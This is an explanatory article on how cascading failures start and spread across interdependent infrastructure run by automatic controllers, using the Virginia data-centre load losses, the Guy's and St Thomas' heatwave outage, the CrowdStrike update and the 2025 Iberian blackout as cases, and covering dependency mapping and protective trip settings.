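# Cascading failures across connected physical systems run by autonomous controllers: how they start, spread and are contained

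## What connects the machines, and what a cascading failure is

At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, a conductor came loose on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia. Over the next ninety seconds, data centres drawing about 3,800 megawatts switched from the public grid to their own backup generators. The line's protective equipment worked as designed, but the transfer was the largest of its kind that PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of thirteen US states, had recorded.

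Control equipment at each data centre measured a voltage outside its limits and disconnected the site without a person ordering it. Power grids, office buildings, factories and hospitals all contain similar equipment. Engineers call these cyber-physical systems, meaning systems in which software controls physical equipment through sensors and actuators. An autonomous controller is any device or program, from a simple relay to a learned model, that decides and acts on such equipment without waiting for a person.

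Most of these controllers do a narrow job well, but they depend on one another for power, cooling, data and commands. An action that protects one machine can therefore cause problems for another, which may have a different owner. *Resilience to High Consequence Cascading Failures of Critical Infrastructure Networks* gives the Texas winter storm of February 2021 as an example. A failure in natural gas production spread to gas-fired power stations, then to the wider grid, the water system and the petrochemical industry, and no single operator was responsible for the whole chain.

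### The control loop

A sensor measures a physical process. A controller compares the measurement with a target or limit and chooses an action, which an actuator carries out. The process responds, and the sensor measures the result, which closes the loop.

| Place | Sensor | Controller | Actuator | Physical process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office building | Thermometer in an air duct | Building-management controller | Valve on a chilled-water pipe | Air temperature in the rooms |
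| Factory | Level gauge in a tank | Programmable logic controller (a rugged industrial computer) | Inlet pump | Liquid filling and leaving the tank |
| Hospital | Air-pressure sensor | Room-pressure controller | Exhaust fan | Air flowing into an isolation room, so that germs stay inside |
| Power grid | Speed sensor on a turbine shaft | Governor | Steam valve | Turbine speed, and with it grid frequency |

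When the air in the building warms past its target, for example, the controller opens the valve so that more chilled water flows. As the air cools, the controller starts to close the valve again. This works only if the last reading is still accurate, because a controller using an old reading will keep correcting an error that has already gone.

A protective relay is a cruder device that monitors current or voltage and opens a circuit breaker when the value crosses a set threshold. The breaker then stays open, or a timer closes it again to test the line. This automatic disconnection, called a protective trip, shields equipment from damage or bad supply.

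Loops are connected when one depends on the output of another. The building's valve is useless unless a chiller keeps the water cold, and the chiller needs steady voltage. Larger systems also arrange loops in layers. *The Troubleshooter That Never Sleeps* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which time-critical control runs close to the equipment, while remote data centres pool data from the whole system and send updated models and control policies back down. The paper illustrates the danger with a constructed example from road traffic. A degraded roadside sensor reports wrong numbers, a nearby computer misreads the congestion, signals at several junctions lose their coordination, and the bad data finally corrupts the city-wide prediction model. The example is useful because only the sensor is broken, and everything downstream works correctly on bad information.

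### Cascades, common causes and slow repairs

A cascade is a sequence in which one failure or action causes the next, so that the damage grows beyond the first fault. The definition includes actions because many steps in a cascade are devices doing what their settings require. Official definitions differ mostly in scope. The German definition, one of those collected in Fraunhofer's *Cascading Effect*, is a chain in which each event causes the next and all of them trace back to a single start. NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, defines a cascade as the uncontrolled successive loss of system elements after an incident at any location.

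Researchers who study several infrastructures together define cascading failure a little differently. In *Modelling Interdependencies between the Electricity and Information Infrastructures*, Laprie, Kanoun and Kaâniche (2008) use "cascading" only for a failure in one infrastructure that causes a failure in a second. They distinguish it from common-cause and escalating failures. In a common-cause failure, one cause affects several systems at once, and none of them brings down another. In an escalating failure, a failure in one system makes an independent failure in another more severe or slower to repair, as when a repair crew cannot coordinate because the telephone network is also down.

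These types of failure need different defences. Cutting the link between two systems stops a cascade, but it doesn't help when a heatwave disables both or when both contain the same software bug. The remedy in those cases is to make the systems differ or remove what they share. Limiting escalation requires protecting the means of repair, for example by giving radios their own batteries.

One event can contain more than one of these types of failure. *Investigating SCADA Failures in Interdependent Critical Infrastructure Systems* (2014) classifies the North American blackout of August 2003 as a cascading failure, because the loss of power disrupted communications, water supply and air traffic. Laprie and colleagues use the same blackout to illustrate escalation, because monitoring software had already failed and so nobody confined a separate power-line incident before it spread. Both are right,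 because each label describes a different link between failures. Disagreements over which label suits a whole blackout are usually about which of these links to examine.

The Virginia event is harder to classify. Data centres drawing about 2,970 megawatts left the grid first, all in response to the same disturbance. None left because another had, so they fit the pattern of a common-cause failure, though "failure" may be the wrong word because their backup systems worked as intended. According to PJM, the sudden loss of demand then raised the voltage, and the high voltage caused another 1,099 megawatts of demand to disconnect. On that account, the event was a cascade started by a common cause.

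Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, gives the same explanation, but a timeline supplied for the same meeting by Dominion Energy, the local utility, is also consistent with another. Automatic equipment had been re-energising the damaged line to check whether the fault had cleared. The last attempts came at 07:57:25 and 07:57:30, and Dominion logs the second departure at 07:57:40. Perhaps those sites were reacting to a new voltage dip from the fault rather than to the high voltage caused by their neighbours' departure. If so, the second wave had the same cause as the first. Site logs showing whether low or high voltage tripped each one would settle the question. All these findings are preliminary.

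### Why one fault dies out and another grows

Headroom is spare capacity that lets a component take over load from others that have stopped. In an invented example, four identical pumps share a cooling load, each running at 70 percent of its capacity. If one stops, the other three rise to about 93 percent and cooling continues. If the pumps start only ten points higher, at 80 percent, the loss of one means the other three must run at about 107 percent. A second pump then trips on overload, the last two would each have to run at 160 percent, and the plant loses its cooling. In general, when *n* equal machines share a load, each can run at no more than (*n* − 1)/*n* of capacity if the group is to survive losing one.

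A family of mathematical models generalises the pump example. Laprie and colleagues describe the CASCADE model, in which identical components fail once their load passes a threshold and each failure transfers a fixed amount of load to the rest. Other researchers have approximated it as a branching process, in which each failure causes a random number of further failures at the next stage. If that number averages below one, the sequence dies out, but if it averages above one, the sequence has a real chance of running through the whole system.

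Spare capacity costs money every day but is rarely needed, so operators are tempted to run without it. Doing so can cost more than it saves. The National Academies cite an estimate that the cascading blackouts in the western United States in July and August 1996 cost $1.5 billion.

Whether a failure can be stopped before it spreads depends on timing. If the power goes out for two minutes, a controller with a ten-minute battery keeps running and the systems that depend on it are unaffected, but with a one-minute battery the outage reaches them. According to a TU Delft lecture on infrastructure, a disturbance in a tightly coupled network will spread unless it is contained locally. The lecture adds that tight coupling also makes a blacked-out system hard to restart, because each part needs another to start first.

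Damage can also feed back into the network where it started. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) describes a simple model of two networks, which can be pictured as a power grid and its communications, where each node relies on a partner in the other network. After a few nodes are removed, any node fails if it is cut off from the largest surviving cluster of its own network or if its partner has failed. The model applies these two rules in turn until no more nodes fail. Near a critical level of damage, a very small additional loss can bring down both networks entirely, even if they looked stable just before.

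That result explains why a long record without a cascading failure is weak evidence of safety. The record can look the same on both sides of the threshold until the extra damage occurs. But the model is a poor forecast for any particular grid, because its dependencies are all or nothing and it leaves out batteries, spare capacity and time. Real systems can often keep running for a while after one they depend on fails.

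### Perrow and his critics

People have long disagreed about whether good management can keep such systems safe. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled, however carefully people run them. In an interactively complex system, parts interact in ways that operators do not expect and cannot readily see. Tight coupling means that steps follow each other quickly, in a fixed order, with little slack. Perrow thought that no organisation could both give people on the spot the freedom to improvise, which complexity requires, and impose strict central rules, which tight coupling requires because there is no time to consult.

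Researchers at Berkeley replied with counter-examples. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, studied US Navy aircraft carriers, where crews land jets on a crowded deck with few serious accidents. The carriers seemed to manage the combination Perrow had called impossible. Formal rank governed routine work, but in busy or dangerous moments authority shifted to whoever knew most. Even a junior sailor could halt flight operations. Overlapping checks and constant training also contributed much to the carriers' safety.

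Scott Sagan (1993), in *The Limits of Safety*, tested both theories against the history of US nuclear weapons and found enough near-disasters to side mostly with Perrow. Marais, Dulac and Leveson (2004), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, raised another objection, to the optimistic side's choice of cases. They pointed out that air traffic control, a favourite example, is safe partly because its designers loosened the coupling. Controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake.

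Perrow's claim also has a weakness, since "inevitable in the long run" is compatible with almost any accident record. But the objection about spacing seems the most useful part of the debate for machines that act on each other, because the carrier crews' virtues all depend on a person noticing something odd and having time to respond. Those virtues can help engineers choose settings and operators restore service, but they cannot help during a failure that ends before anyone has read the first alarm.

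### How fast machines and people act

Protective relays act in milliseconds. In Virginia, they cleared the fault each time in two to three cycles of the alternating current, or 33 to 50 milliseconds at 60 cycles a second. Power Magazine reports that the faults behind an earlier loss of data-centre load, in July 2024, lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds.

Controllers that wait for a message, run a timer or count repeated events take from a fraction of a second to minutes to act. The automatic attempts to restore the Virginia line lasted about 80 seconds, and the data centres disconnected from the grid during that time or just after it. The disturbance took a minute and a half. People need minutes to respond. According to Wharton, the balance between generation and demand was back within limits in nine minutes, and the applicable standard allows thirty, which gives an operator time to send instructions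 to power stations.

The abnormal-voltage alarms arrived at 07:56:15, and Dominion logged the first and larger of two losses 18 seconds later. Even an operator who understood the alarms at once could have done very little. NERC regards this as a general problem. Willkie's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026) reports that NERC has observed large customers shedding load, and power oscillating, within seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time operator response".

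People control the fast part of a cascade beforehand, when they choose a trip setting, a time delay or the amount of headroom. Requiring a person to approve each action is worthwhile only where the physical process leaves time for a decision. Where it doesn't, the requirement either delays a protective action that should have been immediate or leads people to approve actions without checking them.

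Some cascades begin slowly enough for people to intervene. In 2003, roughly an hour passed between the first transmission-line failures in Ohio and the final collapse, which took minutes. The operators could make little use of that hour because their alarm software was down and they lacked an accurate picture of the grid.

### Four kinds of controller

The controller in this loop can reach its decision in different ways. The simplest kind follows a fixed rule, such as disconnecting a device if the voltage stays below a set value for a set time. Engineers can work out from the rule when the device will act. An optimiser searches for the best action under a stated goal and stated limits. Grid software, for example, recalculates every few minutes which power stations can meet demand most cheaply. Engineers can also inspect an optimiser's method, but a small change in the inputs can produce a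 large change in the answer.

A learned policy gets its behaviour from training rather than from written rules. Training adjusts a neural network, using data or simulation, until its actions score well. Google has used a system with a learned core to run data-centre cooling. A language-model agent differs even more from a traditional controller because it reads reports and measurements, writes a plan and issues commands through other software. Xue and colleagues propose a layered design in which large language models in remote data centres study rare faults and draft responses, smaller models near the equipment diagnose and plan, and very small ones on the devices trigger pre-approved safe actions within milliseconds. The design fits the time scales above because it keeps slow reasoning out of the fastest loop, but the paper does not report on its use in the field. The term "AI agent" covers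 both learned policies and language-model agents because a learned model makes the decisions in each.

Most documented cases involve controllers that follow fixed rules. The 2003 blackout and the Virginia events involved relays, timers, conventional software and the people who set them up. Some lessons from those cases should also apply to AI agents. If four pumps are each running at 80 percent of capacity and one fails, the other three cannot carry the full load, whatever kind of program runs them. Two controllers that rely on the same faulty sensor will both receive its bad readings, however they process them. But AI agents are harder to predict. An engineer can compare the settings of two relays and see that both will trip on the same dip in voltage. A learned model has no such list of settings, and testing it on many dips shows only how it responded to those.

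## Mapping what each system depends on and how long it can do without

A machine stops if it goes too long without something it needs, whatever kind of program runs it. To find out where a fault could spread, an engineer lists what each system needs, where that comes from and how long the system can keep working without it, which is called the hold-up time. An ordinary wiring diagram shows connections but not hold-up times, so an engineer cannot tell from it whether a two-minute fault would stop a system.

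### Drawing the map

One way to list the systems involved is to start with a service that has to continue, identify what it uses, and then do the same for each item added to the list. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, built a model of this type with the Veterans Health Administration to help hospitals decide whether to evacuate. It shows how patient care depends on hospital operations and resources, so an analyst can look up which equipment and services a power loss would affect. A second part of the model compares the care patients require with the resources the hospital expects to have throughout the disruption.

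The engineer then draws an arrow from each supplier to each system that uses its output. For each arrow, the engineer records what the supplier provides, the receiver's hold-up time, what the receiver does when the supply stops, and who decides what happens next. Some entries for an invented hospital might look like this.

| Arrow | What it supplies | Hold-up time | What the receiver does when supply stops | Who decides |
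| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid to chillers | Electricity | Less than a second | Shuts down and stays off until it gets a restart command | The chiller's protective relay |
| Chillers to server room | Cooling | 12 minutes | Overheats, and the servers switch off | The servers' own temperature limits |
| Server room to building controller | Computing | None | Stops sending commands | Nobody, because it happens at once |
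| Building controller to chillers | Restart command | None after a trip | Stays off | The duty engineer, who approves the restart |

Electricity is usually the first dependency to map. According to the US Department of Homeland Security's *Sector Resilience Report* (2014), 90 percent of the 3,352 sites that the department assessed between 2009 and 2012 depended on electric power for their core operations. Many sites have backup generators, but how long these can run depends on the fuel. Argonne National Laboratory's *Onsite and Electric Power Backup Capabilities at Critical Infrastructure Facilities* (2016) used 3,174 facility surveys to compare backup power across types of infrastructure. Figures like these can help identify implausible entries on a map, but they can't replace testing a site's own generator under its actual load.

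For some systems, the map should give both the hold-up time and the share of work that continues during it. A generator, for example, may support only half of a factory's production. Rules can also make the hold-up time shorter than the equipment would allow. If a fire code requires people to leave a building that has lost its water supply, the offices inside have to close even though their computers still work.

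### Four kinds of dependency

People mapping dependencies tend to draw the ones they can see, mostly cables and pipes. The classification in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) helps to find the others. Penn State World Campus uses the classification in a course on the systems that support health care.

In a physical dependency, one system needs a material output of another. For example, a coal-fired power station needs coal delivered by rail, and the railway needs electricity. In a cyber dependency, a system's condition depends on information sent through computers and communication networks, such as the restart command in the invented hospital.

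Systems have a geographic dependency if a single local event can affect all of them. Rinaldi and his co-authors describe a power line and an optical fibre hung under the same bridge. Neither needs the other to work, but damage to the bridge could cut both. A logical dependency is any other link through which the state of one system affects another, often because of human decisions. In their example, low petrol prices lead more holidaymakers to drive, which causes congestion. Similarly, a hospital that loses its records might divert ambulances to a nearby hospital, which then fills up, although no cable or pipe joins the two.

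Because the categories overlap, they are more useful as four questions to ask about each system than as labels for arrows. For the geographic question, the power line and the fibre have no arrow between them, so the simplest solution is to treat the bridge as a supplier and draw an arrow from it to each. A flood plain, a basement or a shared roof can go on the map in the same way.

*Critical Infrastructure Logical Dependencies* (Petit and Lewis, 2015) repeats another distinction from the 2001 paper, between dependencies, which run one way, and interdependencies, which run both ways. Engineers should record each direction separately, because the hold-up times can be very different. A power station with a month's coal in its yard can run for weeks without a delivery by rail, but an electric train stops soon after it loses power.

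### Loops, shared suppliers and the rule for spread

Once the arrows are drawn, two searches find most of the weak points. If following the arrows forward from a system leads back to it, the system is part of a loop. If following them backward from a system and from its backup leads to the same supplier, one failure could disable both. Software can run these searches on a large map. Mathematical models of linked networks, such as the one Fu et al. experiment with, vary the direction and redundancy of the links.

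Backup power can depend on the grid it is meant to replace. Diesel generators need fuel deliveries in a long power cut, but *Electricity Protecting Essential Services* found that liquid-fuel storage tanks in Pittsburgh relied on electric pumps and generally had no backup power. Gravity could empty some of the tanks, though switching to it could take a long time. This dependence causes harm only if the power cut outlasts the fuel the generators already have.

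Suppose a one-second voltage dip stops the chillers in the invented hospital. The voltage recovers, but the chillers stay off until the building controller sends a restart command. The controller runs in the server room, which overheats 12 minutes after cooling stops. If the command takes 8 minutes, the room gets warm, but the chillers restart and the failure doesn't spread. If it takes 20 minutes, the servers overheat and the controller stops before it can send the command. Each system now needs the other in order to run, so both stay down until somebody intervenes by hand.

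A failure generally spreads when the supplier's outage lasts longer than the receiver's hold-up time. Engineers should time the outage at the receiver. The example assumes that cooling returns as soon as the chillers start. If they needed another five minutes to cool the water, a command at minute 8 would restore cooling at minute 13, a minute too late.

The time a receiver needs to restart also matters for whatever depends on it. Suppose a supply is out for *T* minutes, the receiver's hold-up time is *H*, and the receiver needs *R* minutes to restart after the supply returns. If *T* is greater than *H*, the receiver stops at minute *H* and works again at minute *T* + *R*. Its own outage therefore lasts

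*T* − *H* + *R* minutes,

and the next system has to survive that long. If *R* is greater than *H*, the outage grows as it passes along. A computer with a 10-minute battery and a 40-minute restart, for example, turns an 11-minute power cut into 41 minutes of lost service. A 9-minute cut would have cost nothing.

Automatic local restart breaks the hospital's loop. If a timer inside each chiller restarts it two minutes after the voltage returns, cooling comes back ten minutes before the server room overheats, even if the controller is not running. Engineers have to check that the restart needs nothing else from the loop, such as a water pump that the same controller operates. A larger battery would not help, because overheating stops the controller. Extra cooling for the server room would help only if it could also restart without the controller.

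Data Center Dynamics' *Staffing levels* reports that on 30 August 2023 lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles from Microsoft's data centres in eastern Australia, causing a voltage dip that shut down chillers in several of them. Some chillers restarted automatically, but 13 did not, and staff had to go up to the roof. The two worst-affected halls had five chillers running and two on standby. According to iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*, the dip stopped all five and only one of the standby units worked. Microsoft acknowledged that it had too few people there at night to restart the chillers in time.

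Brent Ozar's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023) gives a timeline in which heat built up more slowly than in the invented case. Monitors flagged storage and database failures 109 minutes after the dip, and Microsoft decided to shut down the equipment in both halls about an hour later. Nearly twelve hours after the dip, all but two of the database servers had recovered. The chillers that restarted themselves are only weak evidence for local restart. Staff restarted the five chillers in the affected halls several times but couldn't get them to run stably, so a timer might have failed too.

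### Guy's and St Thomas', July 2022

On 19 July 2022, as London reached 40°C, an NHS trust lost most of the clinical computer systems at Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals. Its 371 systems ran in two data centres, one at each hospital, and each backed up the other. The trust's own review of the failure (Guy's and St Thomas', 2023) gives a timeline detailed enough to reconstruct much of the dependency map.

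At Guy's, the heat raised the pressure in the condensers, the outdoor units that release heat from the air conditioning. Protective switches then shut down the air conditioners. The first trip was at 12:18, and a cluster of 17 more followed over 40 minutes. Since the data centre had only four air conditioners, some must have restarted and tripped again. Automatic restart helps after a brief dip in voltage, but this suggests it doesn't help while the cause of the trip persists. Staff began a controlled shutdown at 13:34. By 14:16 the room had reached 50.3°C, compared with about 20°C normally, and some network equipment overheated despite their efforts.

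The cooling at St Thomas' weakened but never failed completely. The temperature peaked at 36.2°C, below the manufacturer's 40°C operating limit, yet disks in the main storage system were failing by 14:22. The system grouped its disks in sets of 20 to 22, and each set could survive losing at most two. More disks failed as staff tried to rebuild the sets. The trust could not establish how much the heat, the dry air and the age of the equipment had each contributed. A hold-up time based on the 40°C limit would have been wrong for these disks.

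Staff had planned to move services from Guy's to St Thomas', as the design intended, but the storage failure at St Thomas' prevented it. The data centres were less than two miles apart, so the same heatwave reached both and caused a common-cause failure across the two sites. The trust found no evidence that moving some data out of Guy's had contributed to the failure at St Thomas'. Each site also had its own cascade, which spread at Guy's from the air conditioning to network equipment and then to the clinical systems, and at St Thomas' from storage to the systems that used it. The loss of the backup then made the trouble at Guy's worse, which Laprie and colleagues call an escalating failure.

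The failed storage also held tools and documents that staff needed to protect and repair it. Remote monitoring of conditions in the St Thomas' data centre ran on it, and the connection dropped at 13:28. Email alerts stopped at 14:16. The recovery documents were also stored there, including the order in which to restore the systems. When staff tried to follow that order, they discovered links between systems that nobody had identified and had to change it.

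The column for who decides would have been hard to fill in. The trust's IT department was responsible for cooling the data centres, while another department cooled most of the estate. An outside company, Atos, managed the computing equipment, and another serviced the air conditioning. At 13:06 Atos received an automatic notice that a shelf of equipment at St Thomas' had reached 43°C, but it did not email the trust until 13:33. The map should include those 27 minutes, because passing a warning through another company uses up hold-up time.

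Both rooms were back at normal temperatures by 17:20, and the Guy's data centre was running the next morning, but most clinical functions were not back until the end of August. Damaged disks, a lack of storage capacity and the small number of people who understood the old systems slowed the recovery. While the main patient systems were down, the trust carried out 68 percent of its usual number of diagnostic tests for July. When the review came out, investigators had identified one case of moderate harm to a patient, 20 of low harm and none of severe harm.

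### The CrowdStrike update, July 2024

Two years later to the day, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers around the world. The American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024), issued that day, described some hospitals with little or no disruption and others that had to delay, divert or cancel procedures.

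Researchers later estimated the scale of the disruption from outside the hospitals, in a study in *JAMA Network Open*. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* reports that they regularly probed the network ports that hospitals leave open to the public internet, and their FHIR endpoints, which are standard connections for exchanging health records. If a service stops answering, it has probably gone down. The researchers found that at least 759 US hospitals had disruptions, and more than a fifth of the outages they observed involved services that patients use or that bear directly on their care.

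This method can cover a whole country without waiting for hospitals to report, but it has large gaps. It cannot detect a crashed ward computer that has no public connection, so it may miss disruption. An unanswered probe also doesn't show why a service stopped, so the count may include some unrelated outages. The figure of 759 counts hospitals with some loss of digital services, not hospitals that had to stop treating people, and it doesn't measure how many patients were harmed.

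The CrowdStrike outage was mainly a common-cause failure. Many organisations received the same bad update to the same software, and one hospital's crash did not cause the next. But the outage also started cascades. The American Hospital Association reported that some hospitals were affected indirectly because local emergency call centres were down, and that problems at outside suppliers disrupted others. A hospital without CrowdStrike software could therefore still have lost a service, and someone probing from outside could not have told it apart from a hospital whose own computers had crashed.

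The update also shows that the rule about hold-up time misses faulty deliveries. A computer can usually go for days without a security update, so an engineer might give that arrow a long hold-up time and consider it safe, but this update arrived on time and did harm because it was faulty. For arrows that carry software, commands or measurements, the map must also record what the receiver does if the supply is wrong. It needs the same entry for updates to an AI agent's model, since a new version could change the agent's decisions without any connection failing.

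### How maps go wrong

Cloud services are easy to leave off a map because the customer often sees only the company it pays. The outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud service in Australia affected the market systems of AEMO, which operates the country's main electricity markets. WattClarity (2023), a website about those markets, reported that its own data services failed at the same time, partly because of the trouble at AEMO. WattClarity therefore depended on Microsoft in two ways, one of them through AEMO. The Amazon Web Services outage in October 2025 also hit many otherwise unrelated services at once.

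The Australian case also contained a possible loop, because a fault on the power system disrupted a cloud provider, which disrupted systems that the power market used. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the loop closed, since the voltage dip was over long before the computers overheated. To find such a link beforehand, an operator has to ask its suppliers which cloud provider and region they use, and what they do when it fails. It should ask the same of anyone supplying an AI agent, because a building's controls may depend on a model running in a data centre hundreds of miles away.

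Backups often share a route. For example, a hospital might buy internet connections from two companies that both rent fibre in the same duct, where one digger could cut them off together. The connections would look independent because the contracts name different firms. The hospital would have to ask for the physical routes, and ask again whenever either firm moved its circuits. Microsoft's spare chillers had a related weakness. Two standby units are enough if chillers break down one at a time, but a voltage dip can stop every running chiller at once.

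Even an accurate map of dependencies goes out of date. The restore order at Guy's and St Thomas' came from a project in 2020, two years before anyone needed it. The trust had recorded the risk of overheating at St Thomas' in 2018, then closed the entry in January 2020 and merged it with four others. Before the heatwave, a manager told staff to watch the temperatures and warned that they might have to hose down the condensers at St Thomas'. The message did not mention Guy's, which had got through earlier heatwaves of up to 38°C without difficulty. The air conditioners at Guy's were nearing the end of their lives, and the company that serviced them said they were designed for only 32°C. The trust could not find the original specification.

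The review recommended a detailed register of the old systems with a map of their interconnections, so that recovery would rely less on a few people's knowledge. It also recommended regular recovery drills, possibly including full outages, to correct the order in which systems are restored. Each hold-up time on such a map should have a date and a source, because a battery test under full load last month is much better evidence than a figure in a ten-year-old manual. Whoever replaces a chiller or moves a server should update the map as part of the job. Staff also need a copy, such as a printout, that doesn't depend on anything the map describes.

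## Checking the settings at which equipment disconnects itself

In the hypothetical hospital, the chillers shut down less than a second after the grid voltage drops because someone set their protective relays to trip once the voltage had stayed below a threshold, such as 70 percent of normal, for a set time, such as half a second. A threshold close to normal voltage and a short timer protect the chillers from bad supply but reduce their ride-through, which is their ability to stay connected and keep working through a short disturbance.

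Site owners have good reasons to choose tight settings. POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary by Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, points out that switching a data centre to batteries costs almost nothing, while a rack of servers losing power can cost a great deal. It adds that the transfer looks like a complete success from inside the building, because the computers keep running and the site's own event log shows no problem.

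When a large customer disconnects without warning, it causes problems for the rest of the grid. Power stations are still generating for that customer, so the grid's frequency rises. Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. Generators then have to cut their output, and operators have to bring the voltage down. One small site makes little difference, but if hundreds of sites have similar settings, a single disturbance can disconnect them all within a fraction of a second. Power stations also have trip settings, and when one disconnects, the grid loses its output and any voltage support it was providing.

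### Virginia, July 2024

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects a line from surges, failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia and left a permanent short circuit. Many faults on overhead lines disappear once the power has been off for a moment, so utilities install equipment that automatically reconnects the line to test it, which is called reclosing. On this line, the equipment tried three times from each end. Each time, the short circuit was still there and pulled down the voltage across the area until protective relays disconnected the line again.

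NERC's January 2025 review of the event, *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, gives the time of every dip to the millisecond. Voltage fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal during the six faults, all of which the relays cleared correctly.

| Dip | Seconds after the first | Length in milliseconds | Cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 42 | The arrester failed |
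| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | Both ends of the line reclosed together |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | End A reclosed for the second time |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | End B reclosed for the second time |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | End A reclosed for the third time |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | End B reclosed for the third time |

Data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts disconnected themselves from the grid and moved to backup power. The utility's equipment did not disconnect any of them. Each data centre's response depended on its uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which powers the computers during a disturbance. In the most common design, batteries take over during the voltage dip and the load returns to the grid soon after the voltage recovers. A rotary UPS uses a flywheel to keep the power on while a diesel engine starts, and it typically stays on diesel until somebody switches it back by hand.

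NERC also learned from the owners that some data centres counted dips. Typically, after three within one minute, an automatic scheme moved the site to backup power and kept it there until staff reconnected it. Such a scheme can work with large central UPS units or small ones in each rack. It makes sense for an owner who takes repeated dips as a warning that the supply is about to fail.

On July 10, the first dip set these counters to one, and the second set them to two half a second later. A site with batteries could get through both and return to the grid. The third dip came 15.9 seconds after the first, within the minute, so every counter with the typical setting reached three at the same moment. About 1,260 megawatts, 84 percent of the total, then left the grid and did not return for hours. NERC describes this moment as the third reclosing attempt in its text and as the second attempt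 from one end of the line in its table, but as the third dip in both.

NERC attributes most of the loss to this interaction between the reclosing sequence and the counters. The evidence for this is good, because the timing fits and the owners described the scheme, but the interaction doesn't explain the whole loss. NERC does not list which sites had counters, and some of the remaining 240 megawatts may have been on rotary units, which would have disconnected at the first dip.

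The times in the table also show that small changes would have prevented the loss. No minute contained more than four dips, so counters set to five would never have operated. If the utility had delayed the second and third rounds of reclosing by 45 seconds each, no minute would have contained three dips. But some of the gaps would have exceeded the limit by less than half a second, and a site that counted over 70 seconds would still have disconnected. These calculations assume that every counter registered every dip.

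The grid coped with the loss. Frequency, normally 60 hertz, peaked at 60.047 hertz and settled in about four minutes. Voltage rose to 7 percent above normal. According to Dominion Energy's slides in NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026), the utility's operators lowered it by disconnecting nine voltage-raising capacitor banks within seven minutes. NERC did not consider either peak dangerous, but it warned that grid planners had traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations, not of this much demand.

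### Virginia, July 2026

The July 2026 event was more than twice as large as a similar one in February 2025, which removed about 1,500 megawatts. PJM reported a total loss of about 3,800 megawatts. Its measured demand fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, a drop of 3,779, or 3.8 percent according to Utility Dive. PJM later reported a loss of nearly 3,900 megawatts in a filing with regulators. The two waves, of 2,970 and 1,099 megawatts, add up to 4,069, which is more than either total. Some sites in the first wave may have returned to the grid before the second wave left, or the utility and PJM may have measured the loss differently. The wave figures are therefore useful for the order of events, but adding them would overstate the size of the loss.

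PJM reported that the high voltage left by the first wave of disconnections caused the second. If so, a site could stay connected through the original fault and still disconnect because its neighbours had. Engineers therefore have to check the high-voltage trip setting as well as the low-voltage one. The UPS models that Schneider Electric described at NERC's conference switch to batteries when the voltage exceeds 115 or 125 percent of normal, depending on the model, so they would not have switched at the 107 percent recorded in 2024. Other equipment at a site, including its cooling, may have tighter limits.

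### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

On 28 April 2025, a cascade driven by rising voltage blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal. According to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, published by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, it was the first blackout in Continental Europe's grid in which generators disconnected in sequence as voltage rose. A panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators investigated the collapse.

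In an alternating-current grid, some energy flows back and forth between lines and equipment many times a second without doing useful work. Engineers call this reactive power and manage it because it affects voltage. Equipment can raise the voltage nearby by supplying reactive power or lower it by absorbing it. High-voltage lines tend to supply reactive power when they carry little load, so their voltage drifts upwards.

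In the half hour before the collapse, power on the grid swung back and forth in two episodes. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. By 12:32 the swings had stopped and the voltage was below 420 kilovolts, within the normal range for a 400-kilovolt grid.

Then the voltage began to rise. POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the panel's final report, says that large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts and that a further 208 megawatts of smaller wind and solar units either reduced output quickly or disconnected. Some rooftop solar systems also tripped on high voltage. The times in ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) show that the bigger disconnections followed within seconds.

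| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation left near Granada when a transformer tripped on high voltage |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts left near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts began to leave across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency fell, and Spain and Portugal lost step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnected |

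Before they tripped, these generators had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. The loss of each group raised the voltage further, which tripped more generators. The three groups in the table, totaling about 2,010 megawatts, tripped in 20 seconds. Including the earlier reductions, Spain lost more than 2,500 megawatts in under 80 seconds.

#### Why nothing held the voltage down

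Most renewable plants in Spain ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output. Suppose a solar farm generates 100 megawatts and absorbs 20 units of reactive power. If its output falls to 50 megawatts, it absorbs only 10 units, even if the voltage is already too high. A plant in voltage-control mode would absorb more as the voltage rose, within the limits of its equipment. Spain had required plants to have this capability for many years but had not used it, according to EPRI (2025), an electricity research institute, and the grid operator planned to start only in late 2025.

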